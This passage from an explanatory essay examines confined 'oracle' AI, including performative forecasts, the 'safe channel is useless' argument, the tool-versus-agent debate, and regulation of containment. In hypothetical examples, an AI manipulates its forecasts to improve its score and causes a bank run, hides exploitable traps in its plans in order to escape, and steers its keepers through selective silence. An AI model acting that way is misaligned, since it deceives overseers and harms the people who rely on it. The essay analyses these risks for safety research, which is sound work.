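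Perdomo proved that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, however people react, as long as the outcomes stay within a known range. But these forecasts may be nearly useless. For example, if an event's probability always becomes whatever is forecast, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives people as little information as a forecast can. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would also come true, and would leave no uncertainty.

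An oracle that chooses among such forecasts to improve its score can do real damage. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the published probability is p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the actual chance will match the forecast. At 10%, the average squared error is 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the average squared error falls to 0.054. An AI that wanted the best score would therefore announce a certain run and very probably cause it. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when its forecast is hidden. The newspaper wouldn't print the forecast in those cases, so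 the oracle would gain nothing by frightening the bank's customers.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing how forecasts are scored solves only part of this problem. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design a score under which the best forecasts are as close as they like to ones that come true, if the forecasts' influence has a known limit. No score can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. A forecast that comes true can also still be a bad one, such as a forecast of a 90% chance of a run when a forecast of 10% would also have come true.

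LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking it only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely a bank run would be if its answer were 10%. The predictor would get no feedback on whether its published answers led to good or bad results. In the plan from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a separate program then chooses among the answers that would come true if published. It uses written criteria that people can inspect, which might include preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

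Heitzig would remove even that choice by having the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule. In a simple version, the set is a range from the value expected if the oracle says nothing to the value that repeated corrections would reach. For company 20, the range would run from 6 to 10.5, provided that investors react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single figure inside it.

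The rule can leave out important possibilities. In Heitzig's example, a start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, while forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. The rule produces a set from 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%. It omits the forecasts of 80% and 90% because corrections that start from 40% lead down to 10%. A variant includes them, but its answer of "10% to 90%" gives the founder little to act on.

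Both LawZero's plan and Heitzig's need accurate estimates of what would follow from answers that were never given. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem, and Heitzig notes that only the estimate for the published answer can be checked against events. A counterfactual oracle has to consider only one alternative, in which nobody reads its answer, and its keepers can test that case whenever they are willing to leave an answer unread.

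## The argument that a safe channel is a useless one

Critics argue that every restriction that makes a confined AI's output safer also makes it less useful. At the extreme, an answer that nobody reads is safe but helps no one. They think a channel narrow enough to be safe can't carry anything that would reduce the danger from AI. Some also expect owners to widen the channel for profit, or point out that confining one AI does nothing about the others.

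### Too weak to matter or too strong to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AI far more intelligent than people will kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soon after one developer has an AI that could destroy the world, several others will have one too, and one of them will let it happen.
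2. A confined AI therefore prevents disaster only if its output lets its keepers stop the others.
3. An output that powerful would draw on knowledge people don't have, so they couldn't foresee everything it would do.
4. Acting on such an output isn't safe unless people can trust the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky guesses that five other developers would catch up within two years. He calls an action that would stop them "pivotal", and gives destroying every graphics processor in the world as an example of how much power such an action would take. A sponge is also safe, he writes, but building one wouldn't stop a rival. In this narrow sense, a confined AI could cure diseases and still be "useless" if somebody else's AI then killed everyone.

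The argument assumes that an AI's power to help and its power to harm rise together. This holds when the AI picks from a list, because its worst choice is as far below the average as its best is above it. It also holds for free text, because an AI that writes better plans can hide better traps in them.

A safe channel can still be useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with the factors of RSA-896. Factoring a longer number would take a more capable AI, but that AI would still have no choice about the factors. Yudkowsky writes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. Factoring is a counterexample if understanding means confirming that the answer is right, but not if it means foreseeing everything people will do with the factors.

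His claim is more convincing for plans that change the physical world. He compares them to the design of an air conditioner, which people in the thirteenth century could have studied without seeing why the air would come out cold. Even a familiar-looking plan leaves many details undecided. Suppose a plan for curing cancer needs a database, and two products would work equally well. If one comes with a default password that staff often forget to change, an AI trying to escape can recommend that one and give good reasons.

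Yudkowsky also argues that people have looked for a pivotal output that humans could safely check, and nobody has named one. This is evidence that such an output is hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

### What an oracle with one acceptable answer could do

Arbital's *Oracle* similarly says that people might be able to build the yes-or-no proof oracle safely but can't see how to save the world with it. The designer of the IP oracle, which uses interactive proofs to leave the AI only one acceptable answer, tried to answer Yudkowsky's argument and rated several possible uses.

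| Use | Possible? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software, breaking codes | Fairly clearly | Probably not |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Designing AI that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designing molecular machines | Unclear | Clearly |

The only clearly pivotal use, getting a design for molecular machines that would build things from individual molecules, may be impossible. People would first have to specify mathematically what the machines should do, and the channel's designer didn't know how hard that would be or how much of the design work would be left for the AI. He also acknowledged that the interactive proofs might be too laborious for the AI, and that it could steer its keepers by choosing when to stay silent, a problem he called potentially fatal. Keepers can prevent this steering by fixing their questions in advance, but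 only if they can already plan a route to the pivotal act.

AI has since done much of what is in the top row. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Neither result gave anyone the power to stop other developers, which so far supports Yudkowsky.

The premise that only a pivotal act can prevent disaster is easier to dispute. Governments might agree to restrain developers, and many smaller results could help, such as more secure software that would leave a hostile AI fewer computers to take over. Yudkowsky replies that joint restraint only delays the danger unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere, but a delay could be valuable if people used it well.

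### Bostrom's and Russell's case for oracles

Nick Bostrom had nearly the opposite worry, warning in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle would be "a source of immense power" and might let its operator dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary of part of the book for a reading group, explains that Bostrom didn't think oracles were limited to minor tasks. He compared them with "genies", AIs that carry out one command and then wait for the next. People who plan to confine a genie might do better to ask an oracle for a blueprint, which they can study before anyone builds anything.

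Bostrom also thought an oracle could be useful even if it didn't share its keepers' goals. The keepers could check some answers easily and test a random sample of the others with more effort. They could also build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and look at an answer only if all of them agreed.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly constrained answers, rather than an AI that acts for itself. He still considered this risky because the oracle would have reasons to escape, such as getting more computing power or controlling which questions people asked.

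This case is strong because it compares an oracle with an agent that has the same unknown goals. If the agent can also write text, it can mislead people in every way the oracle can, and it can also act without them. A restricted oracle may therefore be the better choice even if it can't perform a pivotal act. Bostrom cautioned that ranking such systems by safety is less straightforward than it looks, partly because an oracle leaves so much to whoever controls it.

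### Owners who want more than advice

An oracle's owners may not keep it restricted. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that "tool AIs", which only produce information for people to use, will lose out to agents. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents are worth more to their owners, because people slow down the work and make mistakes.
2. Agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and how.
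3. Owners in competition with each other will choose whatever performs better.

The first premise rests partly on Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast. In the case of the software fault that needs 200 rounds of commands, if the programmer accounts for 170 seconds of each three-minute round, an AI that replied instantly would only cut the job from ten hours to about nine and a half.

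Gwern illustrates human mistakes with a form of chess in which players use programs to help them. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

The premise about intelligence is less of a problem for confinement. Gwern points to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but it could do that inside a box. An AI could also choose its own training data or decide how long to think while confined. It would lose only the actions that reach outside, such as running experiments or searching the web. That loss can be small, as it was when GPT-6 Astra did the physics calculations without internet access.

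Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, made the best case for tools. His example is Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. The program gains nothing by tricking the driver, and programmers can separate the step that finds the best action from the step that carries it out. Gwern answers that people want to reach their destination, not just get directions. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may honestly recommend giving the tool itself more to do, because it is the most capable resource its owner has.

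Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Gwern. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed this work, and each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, that would now be 4,500 lines, which would take twelve and a half hours to read at ten seconds a line. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies make AI act for itself because it makes business sense and users want it.

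Revenue and user figures are harder to interpret. Fortune reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the total doesn't separate spending on agents from spending on chat. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and text-only answers would cover most of what people ask ChatGPT. The pressure to widen the channel is strongest where speed matters most, including in AI development.

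Owners can also lose control without changing the channel. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

### What could hold a restriction in place

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue. The LessWrong post *Why isn’t AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* considers the objection that companies have little incentive to confine their AI, and replies that governments will need to regulate them anyway. A law that binds every competitor keeps careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

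Such a law would work best for restrictions that inspectors can observe, such as an air gap or a meter on outgoing data. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether staff think before following an AI's advice. Governments would also need to know what happens inside AI companies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes 23 policy ideas for AI research done by AI, including more transparency and a greater government capacity to understand and respond to such research.

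Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, but it is weakest for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a wider channel would earn a $500 billion company $1 billion a year but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it gains by widening the channel. Compulsory insurance for a further $1 trillion would cost at least $1 billion a year and make the wider channel unprofitable. That assumes insurers could pay such a claim, and no payment would help if the disaster killed everyone.

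Developers could agree to keep their most capable AIs confined. Each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need ways to check on one another. The agreement also wouldn't bind anyone who refused to sign.

Restrictions that serve the owner's interests need less enforcement. For example, Anthropic's egress limits protect its most valuable property, whereas a limit on what Claude could say to users would cost the company sales.

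### AI that nobody has confined

Even a restriction that never fails applies only to the AI it confines. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that a cautious group's success in containing its AI may be of limited benefit if another group later sets one free. The other group might do this for profit, or because it believes that confinement is wrong or that its AI is safe. People who are dying or losing a war might also release a dangerous AI as their last hope.

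Suppose ten developers each have an AI with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Perfectly confining one of the ten only reduces it to about 37%. Getting it below 20% requires confining six. If one AI is far more dangerous than the rest, as the leading developer's might be, confining that one helps much more.

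Trying to give an AI good goals has the same problem, since success with one AI doesn't make the others behave well. But an unconfined AI with good goals could at least act against dangerous AIs, while a confined AI can only advise people who might do so.

In the comments on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a 2018 post about existential risk, Sotala complained that, as far as he could find, papers by Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong's group and Babcock's group discussed only whether containment was feasible. Another commenter replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew that the world would end if several organisations had one for long. Their real question was whether people who had the only oracle for six months could save the world. The commenter suggested that researchers avoided saying so in public because it would sound like asking to run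 the universe. Sotala accepted that experts might already think this way, but was frustrated that their thinking hadn't reached the public debate.

A six-month lead would be long enough for some kinds of work. A gatekeeper that releases one answer an hour could deliver about 4,400 answers in that time. But if the keepers score an oracle's choices by comparing funded projects after a year, they will have no scores when the lead runs out. Nobody can yet write a test that a program could use to recognise a solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend. So the oracle would have to help with parts of the problem, for example by pointing out the most serious flaw in a plan for building a safe AI, and people would have to judge whether the repaired plan was good enough.

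Other developers would then have to adopt the result, or the group with the oracle would have to use it before the others caught up. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes an optimistic estimate that a project careful about security takes at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. If a careless rival needs a year to build its AI, the careful group needs at least 18 months, which uses up the six-month lead.

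News of the oracle's success could shorten the lead further. Rivals might see how much a confined AI had achieved, conclude that it needed less control, and build a less restricted one to overtake it.
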